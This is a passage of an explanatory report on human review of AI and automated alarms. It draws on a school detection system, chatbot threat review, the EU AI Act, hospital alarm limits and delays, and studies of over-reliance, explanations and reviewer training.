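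The reports are therefore correct that reviewers cancelled the alert and that police came anyway. The software made the original error, and the school district's review step caught it. The process failed afterwards because the principal could start a police response without the reviewers' agreement, and their cancellation did not stop her.

Dismissals that never reach the people who act on flags can do as much harm as bad judgement. The reviewer in the worked example correctly dismisses about 4,890 harmless flags a year and wrongly confirms 100. Losing 2% of those dismissals would lead to about 98 more needless actions, which would almost double the total. A study of her decisions alone would not detect these extra actions.

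At OpenAI the problem with authority seems to have been the reverse. If the Wall Street Journal's account is right, some staff who thought the police should know could only try to persuade their managers. Brian Fishman, who leads OpenAI's policy on strategic risks, told a British public inquiry that experts on the legal team make these judgement calls, according to HeadTopics' *Southport Inquiry* (a weak source, which gives the wrong month for the Tumbler Ridge attack). Central decisions can make a company more consistent and protect users from one alarmed employee. But the managers know less about the conversation than the person who read it, and are closer to the company's legal and commercial worries. Recording the reviewer's recommendation and the reason for overruling it would at least let someone check later whether reviewers or managers tend to be right.

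Neither organisation could count on its reviewers learning from ordinary cases, because a reviewer who dismisses a threat seldom hears what the user did next, and one who cancels an alert may never find out that the police went anyway. Omnilert, which supplied the software, expressed regret over the Baltimore County incident but said the process had worked as intended. An organisation that judges itself by whether each step took place can record such a case as a success.

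### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems. These include systems that sort emergency calls or triage emergency patients, and AI in many medical devices. A chatbot company's system for detecting violent conversations doesn't clearly fall into any of the Act's high-risk categories.

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The system must enable these people to understand what it can and can't do, watch for malfunctions, remain aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it. Article 26 requires the organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

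These duties don't apply yet. The EU planned to apply most of them from August 2026, but an amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as emergency triage, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

The authority requirement addresses a weakness in both cases. Awareness of automation bias is a less certain safeguard, since wrong recommendations seem to have misled many of the doctors in Pakistan despite their training. Article 14 sets neither a maximum rate of missed events nor a probability at which a reviewer must act, so an organisation has to choose its own thresholds and measure the results.

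For systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces, Article 14 forbids acting on a match unless at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. If the worked example used this rule, with two equally good reviewers whose mistakes were independent, needless actions would fall from 100 to about 2. But the two would jointly confirm only 72% of real flags instead of 85%, so misses among flagged events would rise from 27 to about 50. Real reviewers tend to find the same cases difficult, which would make both changes smaller. A two-person rule therefore suits a system whose false alarms do serious harm, but it could be dangerous on a hospital ward, where a miss is usually worse.

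## What reduces false alarms and over-reliance without more misses?

Hospitals have cut bedside alarms by 70% or more with looser limits and short delays, but few have enough data to show that staff didn't miss more real events as a result. Remedies for over-reliance have worked in only some experiments, and some take extra time or annoy users.

### Moving the limit

Setting a stricter alarm threshold on the same detector removes false alarms but also some true ones. *Sensor Modality Versus Pretraining for Recognising Bed-Exit–Relevant Postural Transitions* measures this trade-off for a wearable sensor that recognises when a patient is getting out of bed. About 169 of the study's 7,978 short recordings contained a bed exit.

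| Alarm threshold | Bed exits caught | Bed exits missed | False alarms per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 94.1% | 10 | 4.0 |
| 0.35 | 92.9% | 12 | 2.9 |
| 0.50 | 89.9% | 17 | 2.2 |
| 0.70 | 87.0% | 22 | 0.7 |

This detector is excellent (AUC 0.998), but its strictest setting still misses more than twice as many bed exits as its most lenient. A hospital that counted only false alarms could accurately report a drop of more than 80% without showing the increase in missed exits.

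At UCSF Health, the low-oxygen alarm used to sound when a patient's blood oxygen saturation fell below 92%, which happened an average of 58 times per patient per day. A team lowered the limit to 88%. Wendy Horton, who runs UCSF's adult services, reports in Becker's Hospital Review that this cut alarms by 70% and delayed detection by only 11 seconds.

The 70% drop in alarms is also the share of old alarms in which the patient's oxygen never fell below 88%. The drop therefore results from where the new limit was set and doesn't show that the lost alarms were useless. A patient who stays at 89% while nurses keep turning up the oxygen may be getting worse but would no longer set off the alarm. The 11-second delay can apply only to patients who did fall below 88%. If it is an average, a few of them could have drifted down over many minutes, and those patients have the most to lose from the change.

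UCSF began with a pilot in two units and tracked escalations and patient harm throughout. Horton says the hospital is still monitoring patient outcomes, so her account is good evidence that alarms fell but only weak evidence about safety.

How many alarms a new limit prevents depends on the old limit. Children's Mercy Kansas City lowered its default oxygen alarm limit from 90% to 88%, along with other measures, according to Healio's *Changing defaults could help hospitals reduce pulse oximetry alarm fatigue* (2023). *Reducing the Frequency of Pulse Oximetry Alarms at a Children's Hospital* (2023) reports that the hospital's wards had 1.12 million oxygen alarms before the change, 41% of them for readings of 88% or above. The new default alone could therefore prevent at most about 41% of the alarms.

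Very low oxygen saturation limits reduce alarms the most. Dartmouth-Hitchcock's *Alarm Management* analysed over 150,000 hours of readings from general wards and found that a limit of 80% would produce 88% fewer alarms than a limit of 88%. But with the lower limit, no alarm would sound for a patient at 82%. *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* cites a survey in which the average limit anaesthesiologists considered reasonable was 88%.

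Some developers cap the number of alarms instead. *Development of Machine Learning Systems to Predict Cancer-Related Symptoms* simulated a system that predicts nine symptoms. When each symptom could trigger an alarm for 10% of treatments, 35.7% of all treatments had at least one. The researchers then capped the total at 10%. Giving each symptom an equal share of the alarms raised the positive predictive value and lowered sensitivity. Applying one risk threshold to every symptom produced no alarms for anxiety or nausea, which worsened least often. A platform that uses one cut-off for several kinds of threat could likewise raise no alarms for the rarest kind.

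### Waiting a few seconds

With a delay, the alarm sounds only if the reading stays beyond the limit for a set time. Half of UCSF's oxygen alarms resolved within 30 seconds, so even a short delay can remove many of them. It is also easier to predict how late an alarm will be with a delay than with a lower limit. A 15-second delay makes every lasting alarm 15 seconds late, whereas the lateness from a lower limit depends on how fast the patient is getting worse. However, a delay can completely silence alarms for repeated short dips.

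The gynaecological study estimated that lowering the oxygen limit from 90% to 88% would remove 30% of low-oxygen alarms, a 10-second delay would remove 42%, and both together would remove 55%. The researchers call these figures hypothetical maximums because their data didn't show which readings would have kept falling.

Stanford's children's hospital tried longer delays on real patients. *Mitigating Alarm Fatigue and Improving the Bedside Experience by Reducing Nonactionable Alarms* (Yang, Su and colleagues, 2024) compared four weeks before the change with four weeks after it and four more weeks two years later, in 1,509 patients. Median alarms per patient per day fell by 75% in the paediatric intensive care unit and by 82% in the cardiac unit, and the reduction lasted. Rapid response calls, emergency transfers and "codes" (emergency calls for a patient whose heart or breathing has stopped)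 did not increase. Nurses said they could respond to alarms better, but families did not report better sleep.

The delay was shorter when the child's oxygen was lower. An earlier poster by the same team, *Mitigating Alarm Fatigue and Improving the Care Provider, Patient and Family Experience* (Yang, Su and colleagues, 2022), lists delays of 60 seconds for readings of 80% to 89%, 30 seconds for 70% to 79%, 15 seconds for 60% to 69%, and none below 60%. This is sensible because the delay is longest when waiting is least dangerous.

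The delays account for only part of the reduction. The hospital also loosened its alarms for breathing rate and extra heartbeats, and the averages on the poster suggest that oxygen alarms made up only about three-fifths of the reduction. The pandemic may also have changed which children were in the units, since the first two periods were in summer 2019 and autumn 2020.

Even a 75% fall in alarms would leave nurses with mostly unhelpful ones. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ, 2024) reports that 1% or fewer of the alarms from monitored children on general wards need action. If a ward kept all of those and removed three-quarters of the rest, at most about 4% of the remaining alarms would need action.

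### Why a quiet pilot is weak evidence of safety

Suppose a serious emergency normally happens once every 2,000 patient-days, and two wards try a new alarm limit for a total of 2,000 patient-days. If the new limit doubles the emergency rate, the wards should expect two emergencies during the pilot, but there is a 41% chance that they see one or none and report that emergencies didn't increase.

A pilot with no emergencies isn't much more reassuring. By the rule of three, the true rate could be as high as one in about 670 patient-days. At that rate, a hospital with 200,000 monitored patient-days a year would have about 300 emergencies a year.

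To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling, the wards would need about 47,000 patient-days before the change and as many after it. Stanford's two units have 62 beds in total, so at this rate of emergencies they would need about two years on each side, even with every bed full. The poster reports comparing emergencies over a year before and a year after. A year is far better than four weeks, and emergencies may be more common in intensive care than in this example, but the comparison could still have missed a moderate increase.

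Hospitals have better options than waiting for emergencies:

- **A continuous measure.** The Mayo Clinic's neonatal unit set out to halve its brief oxygen alarms, from 14 per infant per hour to 7. McCauley, Schroeder and colleagues (2021), in *Reducing Alarm Burden in a Level IV Neonatal Intensive Care Unit*, also tracked how much time infants spent within the target oxygen range. Every infant contributes to that measure all day, so a small unit can see a harmful shift within weeks.
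- **A replay.** If the hospital has stored the readings of patients who later collapsed, it can calculate when the new settings would have sounded for each of them. This shows how much warning staff would lose, but not how they would respond on a quieter ward.
- **A drill.** Staff can trigger a simulated critical alarm on a working ward and time the response. AHRQ describes a children's hospital project in which staff received fewer notifications and responded faster to simulated critical alarms.

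### Suppressing repeats

Once a nurse has checked a patient, a second alarm about the same problem usually adds little. The RWJBarnabas system sends no notification if the patient has had a rapid response or a sepsis alert in the previous six hours. But if a patient has a sepsis alert at noon, is stable then, and starts to deteriorate at two, the rule could prevent another notification until six. A safer rule would suppress repeat notifications only while the score stays about the same, and notify staff again if it rises. The before-and-after study at RWJBarnabas can't separate the effect of suppression from that of other changes.

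*A Handbook for Effective Signaling in Air Traffic Control Phase 2* (Ruskin, Corvin and Rice, 2021) points out that air traffic controllers can't mark a conflict as already dealt with, so the software alerts them anyway. The handbook cites an estimate that 62% of conflict alerts at high-altitude control centres needed no intervention. An "I'm handling this" button would remove some of these alerts while the software kept monitoring in the background.

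Software can also check its own flags before alerting anyone. *A nurse-centered edge–server wearable system for real-time monitoring of occupational stress* tested a second model that had to confirm each alert about a stressed nurse. False alerts fell from 9.68 to 1.88 an hour, and the system caught 14 of 24 events with or without the second model. The second model seems to have made the system better at telling real events from false ones, but 24 events are too few to rule out an increase in missed events. Noisier models in the same study caught up to 20 of the 24.

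### Graded alarms

A graded alarm shows the reviewer how likely the event is, for example with a red alarm for "probable" and a yellow warning for "possible". Reviewers can then focus on the cases most likely to be real.

In *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk gave 44 students a simulated job in a chemical plant. The students calculated orders while an alarm system checked 100 containers, 30% of which were faulty. After each alert, they had five seconds to decide whether to repair the container, with no other information about it. Every version of the system raised 68 alerts and was equally good at telling faulty containers from sound ones.

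| System | Alert | Share that were real | Alerts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| One level | Red | 43% | 38 of 68 |
| Two levels | Red | 88% | 16 of 16 |
| | Yellow | 29% | 12 of 52 |
| Three levels | Red | 88% | 16 of 16 |
| | Amber | 50% | 12 of 18 |
| | Yellow | 18% | 1 of 34 |

Students with graded alerts made fewer needless repairs. They did not miss significantly fewer faults, because about 15 of the 29 faults flagged in the two-level version had a yellow warning, and students ignored most yellow warnings.

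The students lost two points for either a needless repair or a missed fault, so ignoring a warning that was real 29% of the time was the right choice. The same habit would be dangerous in nursing, where a miss is usually far worse than an unnecessary check. A yellow warning needs its own rule, such as a check within the hour, or reviewers may treat it as an all-clear.

An earlier experiment by Wiczorek and Manzey (2014), in *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments*, had more favourable results for graded alarms, which improved performance on both the alarm task and the competing task. People did best when they could also check the underlying data. The option to check made people worse at the competing task when they had ordinary alarms, but not when they had graded ones.

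A plain alarm with a strict threshold did even better in Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey's *Do We Really Need More Stages?*. On its own, the strict system missed more events than the others, but people and system together missed the fewest, presumably because people believed its alarms. This suggests that a lenient threshold is not always safer.

It probably doesn't carry over to rare events. In the worked example, only 12.7% of flags are real even at the strict setting, or about seven false alarms for every real event. That may be too few real flags to restore anyone's trust, and the system would miss 35 more events than it does now.

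### Displays that do not interrupt

A quiet display shows the warning where staff will look anyway, without a sound or a pop-up. CONCERN, the early warning system tested in the large randomised trial on hospital wards, works this way. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* explains that the system estimates risk partly from how often and when nurses check a patient. Every hour, CONCERN updates a green, yellow or red icon on the patient list that nurses and doctors see when they log in.

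The trial's preprint, *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System* (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2024), reports 181 deaths among 33,024 hospital stays with the icon and 265 among 27,869 without it. After adjustment, the risk of death was 36% lower with the icon (95% interval 22% to 47%). Unplanned transfers to intensive care rose by 25%, and cardiac arrests did not differ significantly.

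The extra unplanned transfers could explain part of the apparent fall in deaths, because the analysis followed each patient only to the first serious event and so did not count deaths after an unplanned transfer. They can't explain all of it. At the rates in the comparison units, the CONCERN units would have had about 447 transfers and 314 deaths. They had 58 more transfers and 133 fewer deaths, so even if every extra transfer had ended in death, more than half of the difference in deaths would remain.

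Rossetti and colleagues interpret the extra transfers as earlier treatment, which fits the lower death rate. Some transfers may have been responses to false alarms, but the researchers don't report how many transferred patients turned out not to need intensive care.

The trial provides little evidence on whether quiet displays are better than noisy ones, because no unit received the score in the form of an interrupting alert. The icon also did not replace any existing alarms. Because it updates hourly, it suits slow deterioration but is no use for a sudden cardiac arrest.

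A display without alarms works only if people look at it. *From perception to response*, a review of wearable monitors, notes that systems without alarms reduced interruptions but shifted the burden to scheduled checks by nurses. If a busy nurse skips a check, nothing prompts them to do it later.

Hospitals can also make existing alarms easier to understand, which is attractive because it doesn't hide any of them. McFarlane, Doig and colleagues (2018), in *Faster clinical response to the onset of adverse events*, gave 16 nurses a wearable aid for sorting alarms in a simulated ward. The median time to respond to important alarms fell from 8.1 minutes to 3.3. However, the study was small and simulated, and some of the researchers worked for Philips, which makes patient monitors.

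### Judging before seeing the advice

If reviewers must commit to an answer before they see the AI's, they have to look at the evidence themselves, and the AI's answer can't influence them while they do. Researchers call this kind of design cognitive forcing.

The first well-known evidence came from an online experiment in *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), in which 199 people made meals lower in carbohydrate with help from a simulated AI. Some had to decide before they saw its suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. Together, these designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing the suggestion and an explanation straight away. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most, and the benefit was larger for those who enjoy effortful thinking.

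Later results are less encouraging. In Schlicker and colleagues' heart-sound experiment, participants who answered before seeing the AI's opinion did no better once the AI had failed, and possibly worse. In Fogliato and colleagues' experiment on predicting re-arrests, answering first made little difference to accuracy. The dermatologists who rated skin lesions also answered first. They rarely gave up a right answer, but they ignored 90% of the advice that would have corrected a wrong one.

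The studies made different comparisons, which may explain part of the conflict. Buçinca and colleagues pooled three designs, only one of which required an answer first, and compared them with explanations, which can increase over-reliance. Schlicker and colleagues compared the two orders directly. Answering first can only help people whose unaided judgement is good enough to rely on, and Schlicker and colleagues' participants also had a task that was hard to check, so they may have had little reason to trust their first answers.

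If the software records a reviewer's first answer, it could also send a colleague any flag that the reviewer first judged to be real and then dismissed because the AI called it harmless. In the earlier example, where the AI's answer leads a reviewer to reverse a correct judgment on 6 real events a year, the colleague would see all 6. If the reviewer also first judges 2% of the harmless flags to be real, the colleague would have at most about 100 other cases to read. Nobody seems to have tested this in live event review, but the extra work is small enough to justify a trial.

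### Showing confidence and giving explanations

A confidence score for each case might show a reviewer which verdicts to doubt. Ruskin and colleagues recommend such scores for air traffic alerts, though they offer the idea as design advice and haven't tested it on controllers.

In Zhang, Liao and Bellamy's *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2020), seeing the AI's confidence helped people calibrate their trust but did not make their decisions more accurate. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people also need to know something the AI doesn't. The quiz tournament fits this, since choosing between human and AI answers by the AI's stated confidence worked barely better than chance.

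People can make some use of reliability figures. In *How well do practicing radiologists interpret the results of CAD technology?*, radiologists considered the software's false alarm rate when it flagged a mammogram and ignored it when it cleared one. This is roughly right, because if the false alarm rate falls from 25% to 5%, the odds that a flagged case is cancer become five times as high. The odds that a cleared case is cancer hardly change, since they depend mainly on the share of cancers the software misses.

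Confidence scores are also least useful for missed events, the errors that worry organisations most. The bed-exit detector was well calibrated on average, but nearly all its scores were close to 0 or 1. A reviewer would seldom see an intermediate score, and showing a score of 0.01 for a real event would make it look even safer.

In experiments by Bansal and colleagues, explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong, although explanations are supposed to help reviewers spot faulty reasoning. In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) give a reason to expect this. Many explanations come from a second, simpler model that only approximates the AI, so they can sound convincing without describing how the AI reached its answer. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues would rather have experts verify the AI's outputs, but their position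 paper reports no new experiment on reviewers.

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues ran five studies in which 731 people solved mazes with help from a simulated AI. Over-reliance depended on how hard the maze was, how hard the explanation was to use, and how much money was at stake. Explanations reduced over-reliance when they made checking the AI's answer much easier than solving the maze.

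Differences in how long explanations take to check probably account for much of the disagreement. A highlighted path through a maze takes seconds to check, but a paragraph about why a patient might have sepsis takes nearly as long to check as the chart itself. The most useful explanation for a reviewer may be a pointer to the evidence, such as the three messages that caused a flag. The reviewer would still have to look elsewhere for anything the AI missed.

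### Training with failures and seeded cases

Telling people that an AI makes mistakes has often failed to prevent over-reliance. It does not seem to have prevented it among the doctors in Pakistan or the student drone pilots.

Experiencing a failure during training may work better. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of automated decision aids*, trained 24 people to run a simulated process-control system with an automated aid for diagnosing faults. Those who saw the aid fail during training later checked more of the information behind its advice, but still not all of it. Checking more takes longer, and with only 24 people the study gives little evidence of how many wrong diagnoses the training prevents. People may also learn to spot the failure they practised and overlook a new kind.

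Planting known events in the review queue can reinforce training on the job, because a reviewer who dismisses one finds out at once. Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues (2007) tested a related idea in *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks*. Several attempts to stop people missing rare targets failed, but brief retraining with frequent targets and full feedback worked by keeping people willing to report rare ones afterwards.

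That improvement came from a change in the decision criterion, so it also brings more false alarms. An organisation that introduces seeded cases should therefore count needless actions as well as misses. It also has to pay for the time reviewers spend on them. If seeded cases make up 2% of the flags in the worked example, reviewers would read about 100 extra cases a year, which costs little compared with most of the alternatives.

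### Watching for drift

A detector can get worse when patients, users or record-keeping change, or when the supplier updates the model. A single reviewer sees too few real events to notice the decline, and most participants in the heart-sound experiment missed even a severe one.

An organisation can combine everyone's cases, but some faults are still much easier to see than others. Suppose the system in the worked example develops one of two faults:

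| | Normal | Specificity falls to 92.5% | Sensitivity falls to 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags per month | 431 | 639 | 428 |
| Real events among them | 15 | 15 | 12 |
| Positive predictive value | 3.5% | 2.3% | 2.7% |
| Events not flagged per year | 20 | 20 | 60 |

The rise in false alarms is obvious within weeks, and reviewers will complain about it. The loss of sensitivity triples the number of events the system misses but hardly changes the size of the queue. The number of real events in the queue falls from 15 a month to 12, but chance alone often moves that count by four, so the organisation would need about ten months of data to detect the drop reliably. It would find out sooner by adding seeded cases before the detector screens events.

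Positive predictive value can also be inaccurate if the organisation treats the reviewers' decisions as the truth. If a reviewer confirms 153 real events and 100 harmless cases, the value appears to be 4.9% instead of 3.5%. If she becomes stricter, it falls even though the detector hasn't changed. A second person should therefore check a random sample of confirmed and dismissed flags.

Response times need a similar check, because a shorter review may mean that reviewers have become more skilled or that they have stopped reading. In American Banker, the consultant Elaine Duffus warns that staff who are rewarded for speed will probably defer to the AI. *From perception to response* recommends recording whether staff acknowledged an alert, went to the bedside and did something as a result.

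The override rate, the share of AI verdicts that reviewers reject, is the hardest of these figures to interpret. Three very different teams could each override 20 verdicts in 1,000:

| Team | Wrong AI verdicts | Wrong verdicts overridden | Wrong verdicts accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good AI, careful reviewers | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Poor AI, reviewers who catch one error in five | 100 | 20 | 80 |
| Poor AI, reviewers who override at random | 100 | 2 | 98 |

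A manager could not tell from the 2% override rate alone whether all three teams were reviewing well. A high rate is also ambiguous, because doctors who reject nearly every drug warning may be ignoring useful advice or correctly dismissing useless warnings.

To tell the teams apart, the manager needs to know how often each team's reviewers accept wrong advice. The manager could find out quickly by planting wrong verdicts, or by having a random sample of accepted verdicts reviewed again if the AI's errors are common enough to turn up in it. The consultant Leigh Coney also suggests in American Banker that reviewers rate their confidence before and after checking the AI's work, because high confidence with low accuracy is a sign of complacency. A sudden change in the override rate is still worth investigating, especially just after a model update, when the detector has changed but the reviewers'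 habits probably haven't.
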